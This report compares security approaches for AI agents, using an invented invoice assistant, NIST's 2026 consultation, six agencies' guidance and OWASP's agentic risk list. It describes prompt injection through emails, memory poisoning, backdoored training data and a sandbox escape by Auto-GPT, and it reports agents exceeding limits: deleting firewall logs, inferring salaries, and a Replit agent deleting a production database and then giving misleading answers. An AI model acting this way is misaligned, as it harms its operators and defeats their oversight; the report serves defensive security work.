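# Security frameworks for AI agents compared with application security and machine-learning model security

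## What AI agents are, and the two kinds of security they are compared with

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over several steps towards a goal. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and on its own it only produces text. Tools let it act on other systems, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or transferring money.

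Two older disciplines each cover part of an AI agent's security. Application security is the practice of designing, testing and running software so that attackers cannot misuse it. Model security protects machine-learning models and their data against poisoning, manipulated inputs, theft and leakage. Neither discipline was developed for a model that reads text from strangers and then acts with a company's permissions, so their protections may not all work for agents.

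Security agencies, standards bodies and companies have proposed roughly three ways to secure AI agents: extending existing standards, writing new frameworks for agents, and securing the model itself. Many support more than one approach. In this field, a framework is a published list or structure of threats, controls or both that organisations use to plan their security.

### The agent loop

Definitions of an agent differ more in wording than in substance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as language models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from the environment. The programmer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), defines an agent system by its parts: at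 least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national agencies, adds outside data, memory and planning to this list.

Schluntz and Zhang also distinguish agents from workflows. The model directs the process in an agent, whereas code written in advance fixes the order of the steps in a workflow, even if a language model does some of the work.

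Take an assistant in a company's accounts department. It reads emails from suppliers, looks up invoices in the accounting system and can request payments. This invoice assistant is invented, but not far-fetched: the six agencies built one of their own warning scenarios around a procurement agent with access to financial systems, email and contracts. On an ordinary morning the invoice assistant works like this:

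1. A clerk sets the goal: go through the new supplier emails and request payment for each invoice that matches an order.
2. The software around the model assembles the context, meaning all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's goal and a description of each available tool.
3. The model produces an output. It may be a message to the clerk, or it may be a tool call, a structured request such as one to fetch the unread emails.
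4. The surrounding software carries out the tool call, using whatever credentials and permissions the company has given the assistant.
5. The result goes back into the context. Here the result is the text of the emails.
6. The model runs again on the longer context and produces its next output, perhaps a request to look up an invoice number from one of the emails. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

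Most of the security debate concerns steps 4 and 5. At step 4, the model only outputs a request. Ordinary software carries it out, so a developer can add a check before that happens. At step 5, text from a supplier enters the same context as the clerk's instructions and can affect the model's next request. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, write that the model's output in an agent "is itself a control signal", whereas in a conventional application the code determines behaviour.

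### Memory, retrieval, MCP and other agents

The basic loop keeps no information after the task ends. Most useful agents have some form of memory, in which the software saves notes or past conversations and puts them back into the context later. OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that Suwansathit and colleagues studied, adds earlier conversation history and several instruction files to the context before each call to the model. Some of those files are "skills", which users can install from a public registry. The framework treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions, whoever wrote it.

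Retrieval works in a similar way. The software searches a collection of documents or the web and copies the relevant passages into the context. The invoice assistant might retrieve the company's payment policy before it handles an unusual request.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for finding and calling external tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024. By July 2026 the project was reporting close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The MCP specification defines three roles (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The host is the AI application. A server is a program that offers tools or data, and it can run on the same machine or elsewhere. The host creates a separate client to handle the connection to each server. The invoice assistant would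 be a host connected to perhaps three servers, for email, accounting and payments.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the exchange step by step. The client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema defining its inputs. The host combines the lists from all its servers and makes them available to the model. When the model produces a tool call, the client sends it to the right server, which runs the tool and returns a result. A server can also change its tools later and notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

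Tool descriptions are text from outside the agent, and they influence which tool the model picks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

MCP's designers intended each server to receive only the context it needs, without seeing the whole conversation or looking into other servers. The host enforces this separation, along with user consent and security policy. But text from all the servers can still end up together in the model's context, and the protocol cannot ensure that the host enforces the rules. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency quotes the MCP documentation's statement that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and points out that authorisation is optional. The July version of MCP tightened parts of the authorisation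 procedure for those who use it.

Agents also send messages to each other. A central agent may split a job among sub-agents, or the invoice assistant may pass a disputed bill to an agent that handles contracts. One agent's output then becomes part of another's context. One of the concerns the NSA lists is that the second agent may accept that output as valid without any verification.

### Where text enters the invoice assistant and where actions leave

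With all these parts in place, the invoice assistant has six ways in and five ways out.

| Point | Direction | What passes | Who wrote it, or who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | In | The goal and any corrections | An employee |
| Supplier email | In | Messages and attachments | Anyone who can get an email into the folder |
| Invoice records and retrieved documents | In | Amounts, references, free-text fields | Partly staff, partly suppliers |
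| Tool descriptions and results | In | Text from each MCP server | Whoever runs the server, or whoever supplied its data |
| Stored memory | In | Notes from earlier tasks | The assistant, drawing on any of the sources above |
| Messages from other agents | In | Requests and findings | Another agent, with outside sources of its own |
| Email reply | Out | Text and attachments | Any address the email tool permits |
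| Lookup or search | Out | The terms of the query | The operator of the database or server |
| Payment request | Out | An amount and an account | The payment system, then the payee |
| Write to memory | Out | A note | The assistant itself, in a later task |
| Message to another agent | Out | A request or data | An agent with permissions of its own |

Lookups count as exits because a query to a server outside the company sends the search terms to that server's operator. Memory appears twice, as an exit and as an entrance, because an agent can save a note in one task and read it in another.

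Some combinations of these points matter more than any single one. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations (labels that describe what a tool does), the Model Context Protocol (2026) project discussed three abilities: reading private data, seeing untrusted content and sending data out. One proposal it quoted would label tools by these abilities and have the software refuse to allow all three in one chain of actions that untrusted content has touched. The invoice assistant has all three even without its payment tool. The combination creates a risk of data theft, but a fraudulent payment requires only a misleading email and the ability to request a transfer.

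### Application security

Suppose that instead of using an assistant, the company ran a web portal where suppliers typed in their invoices. Its security team would begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the portal, what they would want and how they could get it. The team would then mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The web form is one, because any supplier can type into it, and the link from the portal to the payment system is another.

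The software checks its input at each boundary. An amount must be a number, and an invoice number must fit the usual pattern. The portal treats free text as data and never runs it as a command. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task needs, so the form can submit an invoice but cannot approve one.

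Much of the portal's code will come from outside the company, so the team also checks these dependencies, often with a software bill of materials, which is a list of a product's components. Testing includes reviewing code, sending the portal deliberately malformed input, and red teaming, in which people act as attackers. If these measures fail, incident response involves detecting the intrusion, containing it, restoring a working version and finding out what happened.

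Agents are software, so these steps still apply to them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend threat modelling, input validation, a separate identity for each agent, a registry of third-party components, red teaming and rehearsed incident response. Agent tooling also has ordinary bugs. The NSA describes one in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. The program accepted unverified input, so attackers could use crafted messages to run their own code. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

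The NSA says that authentication, authorisation and input validation are necessary, but that agentic systems bring risks that established defences "do not adequately address".

### Model security

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so an attacker can change what the model does, or learn what it contains, without changing its code. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts such attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and how much access and knowledge the attacker has.

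In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a finished model gives a wrong answer, often without any change a person would notice. Altered images have led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. In data poisoning, the attacker plants or modifies samples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves generally, on a few chosen cases, or only when a particular pattern (a backdoor) appears in the input. The first known poisoning attacks targeted security tools, including systems that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and spam filters in 2008.

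Model theft, or model extraction, is an attempt to obtain information about a model's architecture or parameters. The attacker may need only the ability to query the model and study its answers. Privacy attacks can use the same access to learn about the training data. An attacker might establish that one patient's record was in the training set, which researchers call membership inference, or recover some of the data itself. For the invoice assistant, these four classes would cover, for example, a model trained on tampered data or one that repeats confidential records from its training data.

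Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. Vassilev and colleagues describe many of the available mitigations as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

The two disciplines have mostly stayed separate. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. NIST made the same division in January 2026, when it asked the public for advice on securing agents. It set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, and asked about those that come from the model: hostile data during training or use, deliberate backdoors, and models that do harm even though nobody has compromised them.

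### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, an attack in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, spans both application security and model security. It is direct when the attacker addresses the model, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool call. Practitioners often compare it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

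An attacker would only need to get an email into the invoice assistant's supplier folder. They wouldn't need a password, access to training data or a bug in the accounting system. If the model follows the instructions planted in the email, it produces a tool call in the same format as any other, and the software carries it out with the company's permissions. The attack would be possible even if the security team had secured the portal properly and the model's developer had kept the training data clean. The six agencies give a similar example, in which instructions hidden in phishing emails lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

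Specialists in both fields list prompt injection as a risk. Vassilev and colleagues include indirect prompt injection among attacks on generative AI, classifying it under loss of availability, integrity and privacy. On the application side, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection has come first in all three versions of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Recorded incidents remain fairly few, as the headline suggests. The list is community-driven, so its ranking is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how much damage attackers have done.

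### Four assumptions to test

People who think the older disciplines do not work for agents usually point to assumptions those disciplines make. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to NIST's request, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) name four that they find in most existing frameworks: predictable control flow, bounded trust, no lasting state, and hostile input that defenders can recognise. They write that none of these holds for multi-agent systems. They state this as a premise of a study in which generative AI proposed the threats and a human specialist reviewed them. The premise needs testing, both on whether traditional practice makes these assumptions and on whether agents violate them. A single agent like the invoice assistant may well violate fewer of them than a network of agents does.

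Predictable control flow means that a reviewer can read the code and know which steps may follow which. This is possible for the invoice portal but not for the invoice assistant, and the six agencies add that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical. A developer can choose to regain much of this predictability by building a workflow in Anthropic's sense, but gives up some flexibility.

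Bounded trust is the idea that a system has a known inside and outside, with a fixed set of crossing points. An agent whose tools can change while it runs does not fit this idea well, but much of the profession already considered the idea out of date. Zero trust architecture, in which no request counts as safe merely because it comes from inside the network, predates the current wave of agents. NIST names it among the established practices that organisations already apply to agents.

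The third assumption looks doubtful for ordinary software, which has kept databases and user sessions for decades. The word "stateless" is also confusing here because MCP became a stateless protocol in July 2026, meaning each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. Applications built on MCP can still keep state between calls, and an agent's memory is unaffected. If agents differ from ordinary software here, it is because they store text that a model will later read and may act on.

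The invoice assistant seems most exposed where security depends on recognising hostile input. A form can reject letters in an amount field, but an email announcing a supplier's new bank account reads much the same whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote it. Such emails fool human clerks too. The six agencies recommend filters for prompt injection but say that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many of the common risks. Model security never assumed that hostile input would be recognisable, since the inputs in an evasion attack often look normal to a person.

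## The view that existing security standards should be extended to agents

A company large enough to want an invoice assistant probably already has a security programme, with published standards to follow and staff who know them. According to the first of the three views, the company should extend that programme to agents, and standards bodies should write new guidance only where agents differ from other software.

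The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies tell organisations to deal with AI security inside their established frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline", because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". Agents run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and depend on other digital services, so they face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Organisations can therefore reuse existing measures, including access management, monitoring, incident response and defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others still protect the system). The agencies add that agents can amplify conventional risks, which makes ordinary security more important.

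Another argument for extending existing standards comes from TechNet (2026), a US network of technology executives. It told NIST that many of the most consequential weaknesses arise in the system around the model and its connections to other systems. It listed credentials exposed to agent workflows, poor authorisation checks, permissions wider than the task needs and logs that record too little. Security standards have covered all of these for years. If TechNet is right, a company could remove much of the danger by applying its current standards properly. However, TechNet gives no figures, and its members develop agents and sell security services.

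Anthropic (2026) made a similar point in its response to NIST. A successful prompt injection can do little harm when the model runs inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with few tools, but a great deal when the model has broad file access and stored credentials. This supports the extension view, since sandboxes and narrow permissions are established practice. It also shifts some responsibility from model developers such as Anthropic to the companies that deploy agents.

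Supporters also worry that a separate regime for agents would duplicate or conflict with frameworks that already work. For this reason, the Computer & Communications Industry Association wants new laws only for "identified, demonstrable policy gaps", and TechNet asks for the same restraint. Both were arguing mainly against regulation, and a voluntary technical framework for agents need not conflict with existing ones. Both groups also praise the agent-specific principles of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body. TechNet wants NIST to draw on those principles and to cover agents explicitly in two existing resources, the AI Risk Management Framework and the Cyber AI Profile. So people who hold this view may welcome new guidance on agents, provided it is added to the documents companies already use.

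### What NIST asked and who answered

The largest record of opinion on extending existing security standards to agents comes from a request for information that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued on 8 January 2026 and closed on 9 March. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

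The questions fell into five groups:

1. Which threats are unique to agents, and how are they changing?
2. Which security practices work, and how mature are they?
3. How can developers and deployers assess an agent's security?
4. How can they limit and monitor the environment in which an agent acts?
5. Where would research, government help or experience from other fields be most useful?

In the second group of questions, NIST asked which existing cybersecurity guidelines were most relevant, how widely developers and deployers had adopted them, and what hindered adoption. It also asked whether existing best practices "may not be appropriate for the security of AI agent systems" in some respects.

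More than 930 organisations and individuals responded, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, puts the number of substantive comments at over 80. It reports that the most common position was to extend existing standards, and names Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade associations ITI and USTelecom, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as supporters. They wanted NIST to add material on agents to its current publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework, the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute also asked for agent guidance in existing publications.

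Wallsten and Oh Lam don't say how many filers took this position, and the filers in a public docket aren't a representative sample. Many filers sell software or security products and have already paid to comply with the standards they want to keep. NIST also listed its own publications in the request, which may have influenced some answers. CSET's support carries some weight because it has no product to sell.

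Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the same filers treated agents as categorically different from both traditional programs and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and multi-step action at machine speed. Extending existing standards to agents would evidently take a good deal of new work. A large group of filers wanted new agent identity standards, and Anthropic and Microsoft argued that official definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

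NIST published its own summary of the responses in May as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. It found equally wide agreement that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but "will require adaptation to satisfactorily address agent security". Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The responses are good evidence of what the field believed in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that adapted controls would stop attacks on agents.

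Trade associations asked NIST to keep any guidance voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt it would stay voluntary in practice. Courts could use a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and government buyers and insurers could write it into their terms. This partly supports extending existing standards, because an improved standard would affect companies quickly, although a poor one would spread in the same way. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest technology companies in mind could lock out small firms.

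### How a control overlay would work

The filers' most concrete proposal is a control overlay. SP 800-53 contains controls for information systems in general, and many leave details for each organisation to fill in. An overlay specifies which controls matter for one kind of system, fills in some of those details and adds guidance, without changing SP 800-53 itself.

Control AC-6, least privilege, for example, limits users and the processes acting for them to the access their tasks need. This is fairly easy to apply to the invoice portal. The principle also applies to the invoice assistant, but someone has to decide what "access" and "task" mean. The table, which is not NIST's text, illustrates the decisions involved.

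| Detail to settle | Invoice portal | Possible rule for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the access | The supplier's account and the portal's own account | An account for the assistant, separate from the clerk's |
| What the task is | Submitting an invoice, as fixed in the code | Matching supplier invoices to orders and requesting payment, whatever else an email asks for |
| Which functions are available | Those the developers wrote | A list of approved tools, with changed tools blocked until someone reviews them |
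| How far each function reaches | New invoice records only | The supplier email folder only; payments only to accounts already on file and below a set amount |
| When software checks permission | At each submission | At each tool call |
| What an auditor inspects | Roles and access lists | The same, plus a log that links each tool call to the clerk's request |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated decision to allow access. In one of their scenarios, a company adds an outside scheduling component to a customer-support agent and grants it broad access at the start. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on its stored permissions, the attacker reaches the account-management functions and then neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

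The limits on reach follow a suggestion in Anthropic's response. An agent that needs to read email may not need to read all of it, and one that makes payments may not need to pay arbitrary recipients. Anthropic adds that agent protocols vary in how well they support such fine limits, so a company's tools might not be able to enforce a sensible rule. Least privilege also gives less protection to a general-purpose assistant, which needs broad access by design.

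With these rules in place, a fraudster's email announcing a new bank account should fail, because the payment software would refuse any account that wasn't on file, provided the assistant can't edit that file. The assistant could still request payment of the wrong invoice from a genuine supplier, because its permissions allow that.

Some supporters of extension may not want NIST to fill in a table like this. TechNet prefers guidance that defines outcomes, such as preventing unauthorised tool calls, and leaves the exact technical controls to developers. It compares this to aviation, where regulators replaced uniform restrictions with rules that scale with risk. But outcomes are harder to audit than rules, and an overlay that left all six rows to developers would add little to AC-6.

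NIST plans to write overlays for agents as part of a project first called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the agency renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September required US departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their language. The project still covers ordinary AI systems. NIST proposes five overlays, one each for assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers.

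By the October update, NIST had not issued even a draft overlay for agents. It had released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026. Fourteen months is not long for a standards body, but agents change quickly, and MCP alone went through a major revision in that time. NIST's pace weakens the hope that adapting an old catalogue would be much quicker than writing something new.

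Companies can adapt AC-6 themselves in the meantime, but they would probably settle the details differently. TechNet wants NIST guidance partly to prevent this fragmentation.

### The six agencies' guidance

The security agencies moved faster than NIST. On 1 May 2026, Australia's cyber security agency published joint guidance with two US agencies (CISA and the NSA) and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance groups the risks of agents under five headings and illustrates most of them with an invented scenario.

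Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In the procurement scenario, the company checks the agent's permissions only at first deployment, and other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy, meaning a privileged component that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges.

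Design and configuration risks include permission checks made only at start-up, outdated lists of allowed actions and poor separation between agents. The customer-support scenario falls into this category.

Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with its legitimate access. For example, an insider could ask an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent would delete the logs because its permissions allow it to. No outsider has to be involved. An agent with the goal of maximising uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

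Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small flaw in coordination could lead agents to keep replanning and passing tasks around until they exhaust the system's resources. Other agents may then accept false outputs as true.

The last heading is accountability. The procurement scenario illustrates the problem, since the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the company takes longer to notice the attack.

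These scenarios show how an agent could fail but provide no evidence of how often agents do. The privilege and configuration cases look like familiar security mistakes with larger consequences, but the behaviour and structural cases fit established practice less well. The agencies acknowledge this, describing the relevant standards as immature and saying that "governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always translate effectively" to agents.

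That may explain why they advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may be safer. The Australian Signals Directorate's announcement (2026) adds that organisations should deploy agents incrementally. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition published in July and modified in September, keeps the restriction to low-risk tasks.

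On a strict reading, the invoice assistant fails this test because it reads financial records and can request payments. So do many of the agents that companies most want to use. The agencies observe that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". They think agent security belongs within established frameworks, but they do not yet trust agents secured this way with sensitive work.

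### Whether adaptation amounts to a new framework

If NIST has to redefine the user, the task, the timing of checks and the evidence for an audit, critics can fairly ask whether anything but the control's number stays the same. Extending the existing standards might then amount to writing a new framework and keeping the old name.

Several organisations have argued that existing security standards do not fully cover agents. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, argues that existing frameworks do not fully address agents' national security vulnerabilities. CNAS, another Washington think tank, accepts that input security, monitoring and access control are old concerns. But it says that agents select their own actions, so organisations must trust a system's judgement as well as its execution, and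 it finds no mature frameworks for that. Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the task in many ways "fundamentally different from the cybersecurity challenges of the past". Cybersecurity Dive reported that BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that rule-based controls do not handle agents' unpredictable behaviour well.

Anthropic makes the argument in the most detail, going through NIST's publications one by one. Its central case is an agent that does harm while staying within its permissions, even though nobody has attacked or misused it. For example, an agent barred from a company's personnel system might still work out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it was allowed to read.

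Anthropic finds that the NIST documents it examined do not cover this case, which it regards as the central one for agents. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning leaves out failures that come from design flaws. The guidance on misuse covers only deliberate misuse, and the guide to secure development stops before deployment. An early draft of NIST's profile for generative AI listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped the passage. Anthropic considers each of these choices reasonable on its own.

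The gap is real, though perhaps less new than Anthropic suggests. Database specialists have long worried about people inferring secrets from records they are allowed to see, and employees can misread instructions too. NIST was also aware of the problem, since its request asked about harm from models that nobody has compromised. The difference is that agents may be faster and more persistent than people in finding such routes.

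Anthropic asks for shared terms and definitions, recommends least privilege and sandboxing, and warns against prescribing designs too early. It does not conclude that NIST should start again. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which represents companies that use and secure agents, reaches a similar position. It accepts that agents break some traditional assumptions but calls them "an evolution of AI, not a new paradigm", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The Coalition thinks NIST already has a solid baseline and should focus its new work on what makes agents unique.

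This reply works for much of the catalogue. Agents don't change the reasons for backing up data, patching servers or locking the machine room, and a separate framework would have to repeat those controls or refer back to them. The reply also works for AC-6, where the principle still applies but the details change. It works less well for the salary example, in which the agent could satisfy AC-6 for each document and still produce the result the company wanted to prevent. The agent overlays, once published, should show how common such cases are. Extension will be the right description if the overlays consist mostly of familiar controls with tighter settings, but if most of the useful text is new, the critics will be right about the substance, even if the text is published under the number SP 800-53.

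## The view that agents need security frameworks of their own

In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a fraud that could happen in the invoice assistant's department. An attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant later relies on that entry when it checks the company's policy, and it cites the check when it tells a finance officer that a supplier payment is safe. The officer approves the fraudulent payment.

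Once the false entry is in place, nobody needs to exceed their permissions to cause harm. The assistant is allowed to read its memory and advise the officer, and the officer is allowed to approve payments. People who want separate frameworks for agents think harm typically arises this way, through a sequence of permitted actions. A list of code flaws doesn't describe such harm because the code may have no flaw, and a list of bad model responses doesn't describe it well because each response can look reasonable by itself.

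Authority can also spread between agents. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service where developers store code. It hands a task to a coordinating agent with fewer privileges, and the token leaks along with it. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a request, and the agent makes a private repository public. This is another confused deputy, but nobody at the company decided to give this one its privileges.

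Memory becomes a bigger concern as developers use it to adapt agents without retraining the model. Sotiropoulos argues that this moves risks from controlled training pipelines into running systems. If several agents share a memory, one false entry can mislead all of them.

Harmful sequences of permitted actions predate AI agents, though. Accountants separate duties so that the person who adds a supplier cannot also approve its payments, because someone permitted to do both could commit fraud. Sotiropoulos recommends separation of duties for agents too. With agents, however, a stranger's text can set off the sequence, and the agent chooses its steps as it goes, which makes dangerous combinations harder to list in advance.

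### OWASP's ten risks for agents

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Its list for language-model applications already included "excessive agency", giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. But Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they felt they had to go deeper. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with helping. The review board included Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

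The ten entries are:

1. Agent goal hijack. An attacker uses prompt injection to turn the agent towards a different goal. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, one email could make the assistant leak company data without a click from the user.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation. The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way while staying within its permissions. For example, an attacker might trick it into treating valid records as old ones and deleting them.
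3. Identity and privilege abuse. The agent acts with authority that it inherited from a user, another agent or a stored credential, as with the GitHub token.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. The agent loads tools, prompts or other agents while it runs, and one of them turns out to be malicious or compromised.
5. Unexpected code execution. The agent writes or runs unsafe code in the course of a task. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, ran commands from an attacker's web page, and these escaped from its closed-off environment onto the host computer.
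6. Memory and context poisoning. An attacker plants false content that the agent later treats as true. In an attack on Google's Gemini, the planted content could still affect the assistant's behaviour weeks later.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication. Agents accept messages without checking who sent them or whether anyone changed them on the way.
8. Cascading failures. One error spreads through a chain of agents. A detection agent might mistake ordinary traffic for an attack, for instance, and lead other agents to shut down the network.
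9. Human-agent trust exploitation. People approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation sounds convincing, as the finance officer did.
10. Rogue agents. An agent departs from its intended purpose and causes harm on its own. OWASP's example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name no incident for insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Several of the attacks they do name, including EchoLeak and the Auto-GPT one, were demonstrations by security researchers, which show that the attacks are possible but not that criminals often use them. The evidence is also thinnest for insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, which are among the risks most specific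 to agents, and this makes the case for separate frameworks harder to argue.

### How much of the list is new

Comparing the agentic list with OWASP's other two lists is one way to check how far it goes beyond older ones. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) covers ordinary web software, such as the invoice portal. The list for language-model applications dates from August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its entries.

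The matches in the table are approximate, and OWASP did not make them. Several follow *Risk Evolution*, a comparison by Lakera, which sells AI security. "Shared" means an older list has much the same weakness under a similar name, and "renamed" means the name has changed more than the weakness.

| Agentic list (December 2025) | Closest in the language-model list (August 2026) | Closest in the web list (2025) | New, renamed or shared |
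|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Prompt injection | Injection, loosely | Renamed |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Excessive agency | Insecure design, loosely | Renamed, with more attention to sequences of tool calls |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency | Broken access control; authentication failures | Shared |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain risks | Software supply chain failures | Shared, but loading components during a task is new |
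| Unexpected code execution | Improper output handling | Injection | Renamed |
| Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Software or data integrity failures, loosely | Partly new, because the agent may store the false content itself |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | None | Authentication failures; cryptographic failures | Shared with the web list |
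| Cascading failures | None | Mishandling of exceptional conditions, loosely | New |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Misinformation | None | Renamed, with approval of actions added |
| Rogue agents | Excessive agency, loosely | None | New |

Only cascading failures and rogue agents lack a close counterpart. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes traditional security as obsolete, which is hard to reconcile with this overlap. Lakera's account fits better because it presents the agentic list as an extension of the language-model list, in which the existing vulnerabilities remain but could do more damage.

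The agentic list also has no separate entry for security misconfiguration, which comes second on the web list, or for poor logging and alerting. It lacks the language-model list's entries for unbounded consumption, in which a system uses up computing resources without limit, and hidden context exposure. Hidden context includes instructions, tool descriptions and policies that the developer gives the model but does not intend users to see. OWASP advises developers to assume that people may discover this material and to keep passwords and tokens out of it. The invoice assistant's developers would miss this useful advice if they consulted only the agentic list.

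OWASP's language-model list is moving towards agents. Excessive agency rose from sixth in 2025 to third in the new edition, which is the first to weigh expert opinion against incident data. The new edition also replaces "system prompt leakage" with a broader category, hidden context exposure, which includes tool descriptions. If this continues, OWASP may find it hard to justify separate lists for language models and agents.

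### Two ways to make a list

The web list and the agentic list also rest on different evidence. For the web list, organisations contributed test data on more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP's analysts looked at 589 types of code weakness and grouped 248 of them into the ten categories. They drew most of the categories from the data and took two from a survey of practitioners, to catch risks that tests miss. Broken access control ranked first, and on average 3.73% of the tested applications had one or more of its weaknesses.

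OWASP has no comparable figures for agents, and it says years can pass before testers can reliably measure a new weakness at scale. An expert list was therefore a sensible choice for 2025, but the selection is informed opinion.

The web list also sorts risks by root cause instead of symptom where possible, so that developers know what to fix. The agentic list is less strict about this. Sotiropoulos says that an agent may go rogue because of repeated injections, compromised components or gradual drift in its behaviour, and the first two fall under other entries. Cascading failures can also start from almost any fault. Rogue agents and cascading failures, the two entries without a close counterpart in the older lists, are therefore both symptoms. A company still has to plan for them, but they are weaker evidence that agents have brought new kinds of flaw.

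Most of the defences Sotiropoulos recommends are established practice: narrow tool permissions, sandboxes, short-lived credentials, signed components, rate limits, logs and red teaming. A few are more specific to agents, such as validating content before it enters memory, signing an agent's goals and watching for drift in its behaviour. A supporter of extending existing standards could accept nearly all of these defences and treat them as part of the controls a company already has.

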